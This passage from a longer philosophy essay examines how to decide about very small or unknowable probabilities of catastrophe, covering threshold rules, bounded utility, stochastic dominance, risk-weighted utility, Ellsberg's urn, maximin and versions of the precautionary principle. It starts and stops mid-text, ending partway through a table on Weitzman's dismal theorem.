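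Kosonen illustrates the complaint with a story in which Satan offers Pascal a coin toss every fifty years. Tails means fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth, and heads means bliss on an unimaginable number of planets. The coin is so biased that heads will almost certainly never come up in a billion years of tossing. The prize is large enough that Pascal accepts all 20 million offers, and each time he thinks he made the right choice.

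Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, the chance of tossing roughly 51 heads in a row, though he thinks it can reasonably differ from person to person. The mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion is well below Monton's threshold.

### Splitting a danger into pieces

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a burglar will come during the eight hours she is asleep. Those hours contain 480 minutes, so the chance of a burglary in any particular minute is 1 in 48,000. If she applies Buffon's level to each minute separately, she can ignore the risk in every one of them and leave the door open.

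Pruss (2022) gives a version with money. A machine picks a whole number at random from −1 up to some large number, say, 10,000, and pays the player that many dollars. There are then 10,002 possible results, each with a probability just below 1 in 10,000. The player wins about 5,000 dollars on average and can lose at most one dollar. But if she ignores every result with a probability below Buffon's level, she has no results left to evaluate.

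Dividing up possibilities in the same way can also lead someone to ignore a likely catastrophe. Barrington (2022), in *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, spreads a chance of about 99.9 percent over a million possibilities, each slightly less likely than one in a million. In all of them, one option leads to a horrible life and the other to a wonderful one. In the single possibility that is likely enough to count, the first option does very slightly better. Someone who ignores possibilities less likely than one in a million would therefore choose the first option, even though it almost certainly leads to a horrible life.

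The obvious reply is to group outcomes that are equally good or bad. All 480 burglaries cost the woman the same, so she should add up their probabilities and lock the door. This doesn't help with Pruss's machine, because every prize is different. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* suggests grouping outcomes of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. It concedes that this fails for two million equally likely prizes, each a hundred times as large as the one before, but challenges anyone else to evaluate that lottery sensibly.

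**Tail discounting** works better. The player ranks all the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only those at each end, up to the probability threshold. With Pruss's machine, she ignores the one-dollar loss and the top prize, and the average hardly changes. The woman with the burglar can't dismiss the danger by dividing it into less likely outcomes either, because those outcomes stay next to each other in the ranking.

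### Risks that come back every day

Buffon's 56-year-old has a different problem. If his chance of dying really were 1 in 10,000 every day, his chance of dying at some point in the next 30 years would be

1 − 0.9999^10,957 ≈ 0.67

or about 67 percent. If he treats the danger as zero each morning, he will never see a reason to make a will. The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs pressed an objection about repeated choices in 2016, and Smith and Monton both replied that a person should judge similar choices together.

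*Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this reply to seatbelts. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million chance of death, so a single mile carries about 1 in 500 million. A driver who considered each mile separately might never wear a seatbelt. But the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, and it is sensible to apply the threshold to a lifelong habit of wearing or not wearing a seatbelt.

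That seems right for one person's life. The answer is less clear when the risk is spread over many people. Kosonen imagines people at a celebration who enjoy hearing shots fired into the air. Suppose this happens in a city of 10 million, and each resident has a 1 in 2 million chance of being hit by a falling bullet. With a threshold of one in a million, the shooting is better for every resident, since each gets the excitement and can ignore the risk. Yet bullets will hit about five people on average, and the chance that they hit nobody is below 1 percent.

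So the residents' risks have to count together, and perhaps different people's choices do too. In another of Kosonen's cases, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and many defence stations could fire at it. Each has a tiny chance of success, but together they would probably stop it. If every operator ignores his own chance, the asteroid hits. If they all count the stations together, they fire, but then whether one operator should fire depends on whether there are other stations far away that he can't influence. Kosonen regards this as a drawback. One reader of *Some thoughts on fanaticism* also doubts that the seatbelt argument extends to different people's choices. A driver who skips the seatbelt today can expect to skip it tomorrow for the same reason, but her decision has little effect on what the rest of humanity does.

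Lundgren and Stefánsson turn this into a dilemma for regulators. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one in a million chance of death. In a town of 10,000 people, it will probably kill nobody. But if every town separately decides that the risk is negligible, and all 8 billion people in the world are exposed, about 8,000 die. To avoid this, a regulator would have to consider everyone the chemical will ever affect and all the other chemicals those people will be exposed to. No regulator can do that, and the rule was supposed to save effort. Aven and Seif answered that the rule is still useful in practice, which Stefánsson and Lundgren dispute in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022). Busy officials do need a way to decide what not to study, but that only makes the threshold a convenient shortcut, which they should abandon when they can see that using it will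 have bad results.

### Where to draw the line

Martin Peterson asked why regulators should ignore a risk of 1 in a million but not one that is a thousandth of a percent higher. He answered that the threshold is vague, like the line between bald men and others. Nobody can name the exact number of hairs that separates them, but most heads are easy to classify. Monton suggests letting the weight of a probability shrink gradually to zero, so that there is no sudden change at the threshold.

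These replies deal with the arbitrariness fairly well. It is harder to find a threshold, sharp or vague, that rules out the choices people object to and keeps the ones they approve of. In the earlier example, the devil repeatedly offers a dying man ten times as many years for a 1 percent cut in his chances. With Buffon's threshold, the man accepts 916 trades and refuses the next. With Monton's, he accepts 3,505, and gives up a certain year of life for about a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a very long life. As Kosonen points out, stopping there hardly seems less fanatical than going slightly further.

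A higher threshold would stop him sooner, but it would also rule out ordinary precautions. In the smoke alarm example, an average household had a 1 in 50,000 chance of a fire death each year. That is below Buffon's threshold, so a household that reconsidered the purchase every year would never buy an alarm.

The level below which a probability can be ignored also seems to depend on how many people are at risk. Lundgren and Stefánsson note that a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per person looks less alarming in a population of 100, where probably nobody would die, than in the whole world. In a population of 100 billion billion, even a 1 in a trillion chance per person would mean 100 million deaths.

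Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to do without a probability threshold. He would let people ignore events that are sufficiently abnormal, roughly meaning that they would need a special explanation if they happened. A particular lottery ticket is very unlikely to win, but a win would need no such explanation, while a monster under the bed would. This is closer to why adults actually dismiss the monster. But a danger can be abnormal and still fairly likely, as the failure of a well-designed reactor might be, and Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, reject this version of the de minimis principle too.

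### Better in every way, but no better

Lundgren and Stefánsson show that simple threshold rules violate **dominance**, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens and might turn out better. In their example, a committee is choosing between two playground paints that are identical except that one contains a chemical that can cause cancer in children with an extremely rare condition. If the chance that such a child ever plays there is below the threshold, the committee must call the two paints equally good.

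The committee could use tiny probabilities to break ties. That settles the choice of paint, but Kosonen shows that the problem returns in more complicated cases. In one such case, using Buffon's threshold, a coin decides whether the player wins anything.

- In the first game, heads pays 100 dollars and tails pays nothing.
- In the second game, heads pays 100 dollars plus a bonus of between 1 and 20,000 cents, chosen at random, and tails pays nothing.

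The second game never pays less than the first and pays more half the time. But each of its 20,000 prizes has only a 1 in 40,000 chance. If the player ignores them all, the only outcome left is tails, which pays nothing. She then values the second game at nothing and the first at 50 dollars, so a rule for breaking ties doesn't apply.

Tail discounting avoids this mistake too, since it removes only a few of the highest and lowest prizes. Its weakness is that combining two gambles can push a probability below the threshold. A trader can use this to make money from somebody who follows the rule, even if she plans ahead:

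1. A woman ignores chances below one in a million. She holds a ticket that pays 100 dollars if a coin lands heads.
2. She knows that if it does land heads, a trader will offer to swap her 100 dollars for a 1 in 600,000 chance of 10 billion dollars. That chance counts, and is worth about 17,000 dollars to her, so she would accept.
3. Before the toss, however, the chance that she ends up with the 10 billion is only 1 in 1.2 million, which she treats as zero. The original ticket is worth 50 dollars. So she doesn't want to end up making the swap.
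4. She therefore pays the trader a dollar to withdraw the offer.

She has paid a dollar to keep a ticket she could have kept for free by refusing the swap. Philosophers call an arrangement like this a **money pump**, and Kosonen thinks it may be one of the hardest problems for every version of the threshold rule.

The woman could avoid it by deciding beforehand to refuse the swap and sticking to that decision. But Kosonen argues that combining threshold rules with such resolve also has unacceptable results. Almost any particular situation is very unlikely when seen from far enough in advance, so a plan made then could ignore things that will matter a great deal if the situation arises.

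How much this counts against the rule depends on the alternatives. The woman loses a dollar to a trader who knows her threshold and can arrange the coin toss, while Kosonen's Pascal condemns everyone to a billion years of agony. Each violates a seemingly obvious principle, and Kosonen concludes that every approach to tiny probabilities must give up at least one such principle.

### A limit on utility

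Another way to resist the mugger is to deny that the value of what he promises can grow without limit. If utility is **bounded**, there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, and each extra happy day eventually adds less than the one before. Suppose nothing could be better for Pascal than a million ordinary happy days. If his credence that the mugger will deliver is 1 in 10 quadrillion, the offer is worth at most about nine millionths of a second of happiness, whatever the mugger promises.

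The view that utility is bounded is orthodox in decision theory, because the standard axioms for rational preference imply it. It is also consistent with expected utility and needs no probability threshold. However, it causes problems when an outcome is already close to the limit.

Suppose the utility of n million miserable lives is

u(n) = −(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

Suppose the worst possible utility is −1, and each extra million miserable lives covers half of the remaining distance to it. Two options each depend on a coin toss. With the first, heads means 100 million miserable lives and tails means a lollipop for one person. With the second, heads means 100 billion miserable lives and tails means lollipops for two people. The first 100 million lives bring utility within 10⁻³⁰ of the limit, so the additional 99.9 billion matter less than the second lollipop, even if a lollipop is a trillion times less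 important than the first miserable life. Kosonen, who takes the example from Beckstead and Thomas, calls this result ethically untenable.

An upper limit on value can also make choices depend on the distant past. If history was so good that the world is already close to the limit, more happy lives now add almost nothing. Suppose one option helps a great many people only if history was that good, and another helps a few people only if history was mediocre. Someone who is nearly sure that history was that good might still prefer the second option.

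Raising the limit makes these cases rarer, but it also lets the mugger promise more. If the limit were a thousand quadrillion happy days, he could again offer Pascal 100 days in expectation. A limit is probably easiest to defend when it applies to the value of a person's own life, since she may reasonably find that a thousand times more money or years would not make her life a thousand times better. It is much harder to believe that the last billion victims of a disaster matter less than the first billion.

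### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations* (2019), the philosopher Christian Tarsney starts from stochastic dominance, a principle that almost every decision theorist accepts. One option **stochastically dominates** another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach or exceed that level, and for some level it is more likely to. In his example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails stochastically dominates one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads.

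| Chance of winning | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0 dollars | 100% | 100% |
| At least 1 dollar | 50% | 50% |
| At least 2 dollars | 0% | 50% |

The Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket, even though it pays less if the coin lands heads, because every figure in its column is at least as high and one is higher. Tarsney proposes that a rational person must reject stochastically dominated options and may choose any of the others.

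This looks far too permissive, because it would allow someone to choose a 51 percent chance of saving 10 people over a 50 percent chance of saving 1,000. Tarsney answers that people who care about the total good in the world don't know how much good it contains apart from the effects of their own choice. This **background uncertainty** changes which options are dominated.

A woman can either save one life for certain or take a 50 percent chance of saving three. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other, because the first is more likely to save at least one life and the second is more likely to save at least three. This changes if we count all the good lives in the world and her estimate of that total is off by 1,000 on average, in either direction. Saving one life then slightly raises the chance that the total reaches any given number. The gamble raises it about one and a half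 times as much, since half the time it adds three lives. The gamble therefore gives a better chance of reaching every total, so she must take it, as expected utility recommends.

The result is different for a tiny chance of an enormous prize. A gamble with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of success can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than that, however large the prize. Saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching totals near her estimate by far more. So the gamble doesn't dominate the certain rescue, and she may refuse it.

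The table shows how uncertain she would have to be before each gamble dominated saving one life. All the gambles save 1.5 lives in expectation.

| Gamble | Average error needed in her estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 chance of saving 3 | About 2 lives |
| 1 in 1,000 chance of saving 1,500 | About 1,700 lives |
| 1 in a million chance of saving 1.5 million | About 1.7 million lives |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of saving 15 quadrillion | About 17 quadrillion lives |

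(These figures assume that the probability of a larger error falls off exponentially. With a normal bell curve, very large errors are too rare for the argument to work.)

So Tarsney can explain without a threshold why ordinary gambles on saving lives are worth taking and why Pascal doesn't have to accept the mugger's. But he doesn't forbid Pascal to pay. His view is also of little help to someone who cares only about her own life and has a good idea of how it will go. And people who know very little about the universe may be uncertain by quadrillions of lives, and would then have to accept very long shots. It is odd that not knowing whether distant planets are inhabited should oblige anyone to gamble on Earth, and Tarsney spends a section defending this implication.

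### Giving more weight to the worst

Caution can also mean paying more attention to bad outcomes than expected utility allows. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed **risk-weighted expected utility**, in which a person chooses a function r that says how much an improvement counts when she has only some probability of getting it. With two possible outcomes, and a probability p of the better one, the value of an option is

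u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse))

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is averse to risk. Suppose she has a 99 percent chance of being fine and a 1 percent chance of disaster. Since 0.99² is 0.9801, the disaster gets a weight of 1 − 0.9801 = 0.0199, or about 2 percent. People often misjudge small probabilities, but she knows that the chance is 1 percent and gives the disaster about twice the weight that expected utility would.

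| Chance | Weight if it is the worst outcome | Weight if it is the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 in 10 quadrillion | About 1 in 5 quadrillion | 1 in 10³² |

For an unlikely catastrophe, this function roughly halves the probability at which a precaution becomes worth taking. The smoke alarm that was worth buying at 1 in 125,000 is now worth buying at 1 in 250,000. So someone who takes more precautions than expected utility recommends hasn't necessarily misjudged the probabilities.

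The same function makes a mugger's threats twice as alarming. It makes his promises much less attractive, but if utility has no limit, he can still make up for the smaller weight by promising more.

Buchak's theory is controversial for other reasons. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs argue that only people who maximise ordinary expected utility are rational, and Briggs adds that Buchak's followers lose a useful method for simplifying complicated decisions. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that these arguments fail. Even if she is right, her theory doesn't determine how cautious to be. Someone who chooses p² has no obvious argument against a neighbour who chooses p³ and worries three times as much as expected utility recommends.

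### Which catastrophes fall below the line?

Few of the dangers that people seriously discuss are unlikely enough for a threshold rule to matter.

| Danger | Estimated probability | Below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon)? | Below 1 in a million? | Below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth, highest estimate | 3.1 percent | No | No | No |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100, median superforecaster | 0.38 percent | No | No | No |
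| Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 24 February 2025 | 1 in 26,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Strangelet disaster at RHIC, upper limit over ten years | 1 in 50 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mugger with magic powers | 1 in 10 quadrillion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, Mangano's figure | Below 1 in 10⁴⁰ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The figure for RHIC is only an upper limit, so the real probability may be below Monton's threshold too. The last figure assumes that the physicists' argument is sound, and even a small chance of a flaw could lift the total probability above Monton's threshold. To use a threshold against fears about AI, a critic would first have to show that the probability is much lower than the superforecasters think. It would have to be about 40 times lower for Buffon's threshold, thousands of times lower for one in a million, and trillions of times lower for Monton's.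 Most of the critic's case would then rest on that lower estimate rather than on the threshold.

A donor could make a better case against campaigns to prevent catastrophe by applying a threshold to the chance that her own money makes the difference, which is much smaller than the chance of the disaster. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* cites conservative estimates that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 100,000. The essay calls that far too high to ignore, although Buffon would have ignored it. If every dollar does equal good, a donation of 10 dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 10 trillion. That is below every regulatory level mentioned here but 200 times Monton's threshold, which would exclude only donations of less than five cents. If all the donations are counted together, as the seatbelt argument suggests, the reduction is again 1 in 100,000.

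A threshold for ignoring small probabilities would matter more if the best projects already had all the money they could use. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* imagines a researcher whose work would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100 billion billion. If the future could hold a trillion trillion people, this work would save 10,000 lives in expectation. The essay favors treating the chance as zero and funding a charity that helps people now instead.

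The probability suggested earlier for the monster under the bed, 1 in a quadrillion, is twice Monton's threshold, so a parent who follows Monton would have to include it in the calculation. But if the child's death would be as bad as losing 10 million dollars, the expected loss is a millionth of a cent, and the parent can go back to bed without any special rule for tiny probabilities.

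## What should be done when no probability can be given?

A parent can assign the monster a probability of 1 in a quadrillion, and astronomers could assign the asteroid impact a probability of 3.1 percent. For many threats, nobody can defend such a figure, so expected utility and threshold rules cannot be applied.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations where people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, as a fire insurer does. He kept "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to such a group, as when a manufacturer guesses whether people will want a new product. Decision theorists now often call the second kind **deep uncertainty**, meaning that the evidence doesn't support any single probability.

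Knight thought the distinction between measurable and unmeasurable odds made no difference to how someone acts in a single isolated case. An insurer can pool thousands of houses, but a person with one decision to make states his opinion as a probability and treats it like any other odds. Knight added that few decisions are isolated, except perhaps one that puts a person's whole fortune or life at stake. By his reasoning, it hardly matters whether anyone can measure the odds of a threat to everything we have, though many later writers have thought the opposite.

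### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people treat unknown odds differently from known ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg. He described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. A player bets on a color, draws one ball, and wins $100 if the ball is that color.

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 |
| Black | Between 0 and 2/3 |
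| Red or yellow | Between 1/3 and 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which makes sense if they think red is more likely. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Yellow wins both bets, so this makes sense only if they think black is more likely than red. No set of probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg tried the bets on leading decision theorists, and several, including Leonard Savage, kept their choices after seeing the conflict, even though those choices violate Savage's own axioms of rational choice.

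In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) concluded that many people act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply, even though they don't expect it. He proposed a rule that averages a person's best guess and the worst case, with more weight on the guess the more she trusts it. Suppose her best guess is that black and yellow are equally common, and she gives the guess and the worst case equal weight. She then treats a bet on black as having a 1/6 chance of winning, halfway between 1/3 and 0, so she prefers red, which has a 1/3 chance. She treats "red or yellow" as having a 1/2 chance, so she prefers "black or yellow", which has a 2/3 chance.

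The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that a player can remove the unknown odds with a coin. If she bets on black after heads and on yellow after tails, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3, whatever the mix of black and yellow. She therefore has no reason to pay extra for red. The argument works for urns because black and yellow are interchangeable, but a coin toss can't cancel out what we don't know about a catastrophe.

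Distrust of unknown odds also differs from the caution in Buchak's theory, which gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when their probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* treats them as separate reasons for attending to the worst case, and a person could accept either without the other.

### From one in a million to one in a hundred

Suppose a town lies below an old dam of a unique design. Engineers can say only that the dam's chance of collapsing is between 1 in a million and 1 in 100. A collapse would do $1 billion of damage, and a $100,000 repair would certainly prevent it.

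The break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, which falls inside the range. If the true chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is 1,000 dollars and the repair costs a hundred times that, so it isn't worth making. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is 10 million dollars and the repair is well worth its cost.

The engineers might suggest using the middle of the range, which depends on how they measure it. The halfway point is about 1 in 200, which easily justifies the repair. If they count in factors of ten, the middle is 1 in 10,000, and the repair only just breaks even. Someone who thinks the true figure is equally likely to lie in each factor of ten should instead use the average, about 1 in 920, because expected utility depends on it. The average is higher than 1 in 10,000 because the high values raise it far more than the low ones reduce it.

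A worst-case rule doesn't require choosing a middle value from the range of probabilities. The simplest is **maximin**, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome with the repair is a bill for 100,000 dollars, while the worst without it is a flood that costs a billion, so maximin favors the repair. Another rule, **minimax regret**, measures how much worse each option could turn out than the best alternative, and picks the option for which that maximum difference is smallest. A less extreme rule uses probabilities but takes the highest probability of a flood in the range.

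All of these rules favour a repair at 100,000 dollars. They disagree wildly about how much more the town should be willing to pay.

| Rule | Most the town would pay for the repair |
|---|---|
| Expected loss at 1 in a million | 1,000 dollars |
| Expected loss at 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 dollars |
| Expected loss at 1 in 920 | About 1.1 million dollars |
| Expected loss at 1 in 200 | 5 million dollars |
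| Expected loss at 1 in 100, the highest value | 10 million dollars |
| Minimax regret | 500 million dollars |
| Maximin | 1 billion dollars |

Under maximin, the town should spend 999 million dollars to avoid a billion-dollar loss that has at most a 1 percent chance of happening. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a simpler example, in which one option is worth 7 or 6 and another is worth 15 or 5. The rule requires choosing the first option because its lower result is 6 and the other's is 5, even if the lower results have only a 1 percent chance of happening.

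Worst-case rules can differ on which choice is the cautious one. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate may save it, but the lake may also recover or die regardless, and the chemical will harm animals that drink the water. If the dead lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it. Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst result, therefore favors leaving the lake alone. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice. Leaving the lake alone is 7 worse than treating it if the chemical would have saved it, while treating it is only 5 worse than leaving it alone if the chemical makes no difference to its survival, so this rule favors adding the chemical.

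Maximin is no help to parents deciding what to do about a monster under the bed, because it doesn't specify which outcomes to count as possible. If they include "a monster eats the child", maximin requires them to accept any loss less bad than the child's death to prevent it, even if they think it has a 1 in a quadrillion chance, whereas if they leave it out, they should give up nothing to prevent it.

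### The precautionary principle

Environmental law has faced the same problem for decades. The **precautionary principle** is a family of rules that call for protection against serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. Governments adopted a well-known version in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty shall ...".

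This is a weak version, because it forbids one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't require anyone to act. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one at the Wingspread conference in 1998. They said that people should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even before science has fully established cause and effect. They also put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity that raises such a threat, rather than on the public.

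Supporters of the precautionary principle often cite asbestos, which people kept using because nobody had yet proved that it caused lung disease. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined both such cases and alleged cases of too much precaution. He found that delay had often done serious and lasting harm, whereas many of the supposed overreactions had led to no regulation or to something mild, such as a warning label on American products containing saccharin. His review is better evidence than a list of ignored warnings, though neither set of cases is a random sample.

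Economics offers another reason to treat irreversible damage differently. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if we expect to learn more later, an option that can be undone has extra value. Clearing a rainforest can't be undone, so a country that leaves it standing keeps the choice open while it learns more. This argument sometimes favours acting quickly, since carbon dioxide that people emit while waiting for better evidence will stay in the air for a century or more.

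The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle is incoherent. He takes it to require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Suppose a new heart drug might have a fatal side effect. The principle then forbids approving it. But refusing approval might kill patients whom the drug would have saved, so the principle forbids that too. Sunstein thinks the weak version avoids this problem only because it is trivial, since nobody insists on certainty before acting.

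The weak version is less trivial than he suggests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people have repeatedly cited a lack of proof as a reason not to act against a dangerous product. Defenders of the strong version reply that most statements of it cover only severe dangers, and that acting and not acting are seldom equally dangerous. The dangers were unequal for asbestos, which had substitutes, but less clearly so for the heart drug. To decide which danger is greater, a regulator needs some idea of how likely each one is.

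### A monster in the wardrobe

The philosopher Neil Manson makes a related objection to what he calls the catastrophe principle, which demands a precaution whenever an activity could lead to catastrophe. In a passage quoted in a student essay, *Final paper for PHIL321*, he says that a possible catastrophe can't rationally compel us to adopt a remedy unless we know that the remedy won't have catastrophic results itself. This is a version of the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, because for any disaster we can imagine, we can imagine another that the precaution would cause.

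Suppose a father decides to burn a bed because there might be a monster under it. His daughter objects that there might be a worse monster in the wardrobe, and that only the monster under the bed keeps that one from coming out. Nobody has disproved either story. Under the catastrophe principle, the father should therefore both burn the bed and keep it.

The father could add a condition that a precaution must not itself risk a catastrophe. But if a bare possibility counts as a risk, no precaution will ever meet that condition, because his daughter can always think of another monster. So he has to ask for some evidence before he counts something as a danger.

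Once he does, the objection loses its force against real dangers. A faulty boiler can fill a bedroom with carbon monoxide, and an opponent of gas alarms can imagine that the alarm's beeping will summon something from the wardrobe. Blood tests and death certificates provide evidence that the gas kills, but there is no evidence that the beeping summons anything. So Manson's argument defeats a principle that accepts merely imagined dangers, but not one that requires evidence. The remaining question is how much evidence to require, and whether anyone can specify the amount without a probability.

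### Deciding which threats are realistic

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue maximin in 2006 by limiting it to cases where it seems sensible. He took his conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. People can't know the probabilities, or have strong reason to distrust them.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
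3. The options they would reject could have unacceptable results.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

These conditions rule out maximin's worst advice. The town should still repair the dam for $100,000, since it can easily spare the money and could not bear the flood. It should not spend $999 million, because that is nearly as much as the flood would cost, and so would not guarantee the town an acceptable outcome.

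The monster fails the fourth condition. It arguably fails the first as well, because a parent who can't say whether the chance is 1 in a quadrillion or 1 in a quintillion still knows enough about animals and bedrooms to be confident that it is tiny.

If a "realistic" threat is one with a probability above 1 in a million, then Gardiner's principle includes a threshold rule and needs the numbers it was meant to do without. One alternative is to require a mechanism. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, quotes a version that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity can lead to catastrophe. The dam meets this condition because water pressure can crack old concrete, but the monster does not, because biology rules it out.

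This test separates the monster from the dam without a probability, but the strangelet also passes it, because it had a possible mechanism even though physicists thought it extremely unlikely. David Resnik, who defends a principle based on plausible threats, accepts this consequence and says a threat can be plausible even if we think it almost impossible. Anyone who wants to treat the strangelet differently from the dam has to say that the strangelet is much less likely.

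Greg Bognar argues that Gardiner's principle is unnecessary because, in the cases it covers, we would reach the same decision by giving every outcome an equal probability and maximising expected utility. Like Alexander's rule for complete ignorance, this method gives the monster a 50 percent chance unless somebody has already ruled it out, so Bognar needs a test for realistic threats as much as Gardiner does. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects instead that several precautionary practices used in navigation match our intuitions better than any single rule.

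Sunstein proposes his own principle, which applies only to catastrophes. In its modest form, regulators must consider the expected loss from a catastrophe even when it is very unlikely, which ordinary expected utility already requires. In its bolder form, regulators who can't assign probabilities should avoid the worst case unless doing so costs too much or creates a similar danger. Limiting the principle to catastrophes keeps officials from applying it to minor harms. But the limit doesn't exclude the monster under the bed, because anyone can turn a small imaginary danger into a catastrophic one by saying that the monster will eat every child in the world.

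Steel's version comes closest to excluding the monster without a number. He requires a precaution to be proportional, which for him has two parts. The first, **consistency**, means that the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. The other, **efficiency**, means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes. Applying his version takes three steps:

1. Choose the harm to avoid, such as the death of a child at home.
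2. Find the weakest standard of evidence under which the principle never forbids what it recommends.
3. Take the cheapest precaution that this standard supports.

If a bare possibility is enough evidence, the father must both burn the bed because of one monster and keep it because of the other. He therefore has to require more evidence, until at least one monster fails the standard. Since there is no more evidence for one than for the other, both fail, and he keeps the bed. He still buys the gas alarm, because the evidence for the danger of carbon monoxide is good enough to meet the higher standard and nobody has any evidence that gas alarms are deadly.

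The method works less well for the heart drug, where there may be respectable evidence of danger on both sides. Raising the standard of evidence until only one danger meets it would mean ignoring the other, even if the other is nearly as well supported and would kill more people. A regulator would do better to compare the likely deaths from each danger, using ranges of probabilities if she has nothing more exact.

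### The ruin argument

Some disasters are final, just as a gambler who loses all his money can't make another bet, however good it would have been. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their version of the precautionary principle on avoiding this kind of ruin, in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They would forbid any action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe. They argue that small risks of ruin, repeated often enough, add up to certain ruin, and that cost-benefit analysis doesn't apply because the harm may be infinite.

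Limiting the principle to global ruin is an improvement. Taleb and colleagues would leave most risks to ordinary methods, so their principle doesn't forbid a heart drug that could harm only the people who take it. It also doesn't apply to a monster that threatens only one bedroom. If a child claims that the monster will go on to eat the whole world, zoologists can be almost certain that it won't.

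But near-certainty is a probability close to 1, so Taleb and colleagues still use probability to decide which threats count. Their demand is easier to meet than a full calculation, because it requires only confidence that the danger lies below some very low level. It also fits badly with treating ruin as infinitely bad, since even a product that scientists are 99.9999 percent sure is safe would then have infinite expected harm. So would a ban, if there is any chance that giving up a hardier crop leads to famine, war and extinction.

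Repeated risks add up to certain ruin if the chance of ruin stays the same each time, but not if it falls fast enough. If a new technology has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing ruin in its first year, and that chance halves every year as people learn to handle it, the total chance never reaches 1 in 500.

Critics of precaution in general, such as John Graham, argue that innovation works by trial and error, and that a society that forbids the trials will end up less safe. Taleb and colleagues have a good answer for errors that would cause ruin, which is that nobody would be left to learn from them. Their answer depends on correctly identifying which trials could cause ruin, and most of the disagreement about genetically modified crops is over whether growing them could.

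### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a similar conclusion in 2009 while working within expected utility theory. His **dismal theorem** concerns dangers on which we have limited data, such as extreme climate change. It combines a statistical fact with an assumption about how bad a disaster can be.

A result above 10 has a chance of about 1 in 10²³ on the bell curve Karnofsky used, which has a spread of 1. That figure is right only if we know the spread, and with few observations we have to estimate it. If we give a 1 in 100 credence to the possibility that the spread is really 5, the chance of a result above 10 rises to about 1 in 4,400, almost all of it from that possibility. If we allow for every possible spread, the probability of a result falls very slowly as results get more extreme. Statisticians call such a distribution **fat-tailed**.

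The rest of the argument goes as follows:

1. We have few relevant data, so the distribution of possible disasters has a fat tail.
2. As people become poorer, each further loss hurts them more, and the harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
3. In a fat tail, the probabilities shrink more slowly than the harms grow.
4. So the expected loss has no finite limit.

To see how this happens in a simplified case, suppose that the harm doubles each time a disaster halves the world's consumption, so that n halvings cause a harm of 2ⁿ. The chance of n halvings might be 1 in n⁴ with a fat tail, or e^(−n²/2) with a thin tail like that of a bell curve.

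| Halvings | Harm | Chance with a fat tail | Harm × chance, fat tail | Harm × chance, thin tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 1 in 625 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 in 160,000 | 6.6 | About 10⁻⁸¹ |
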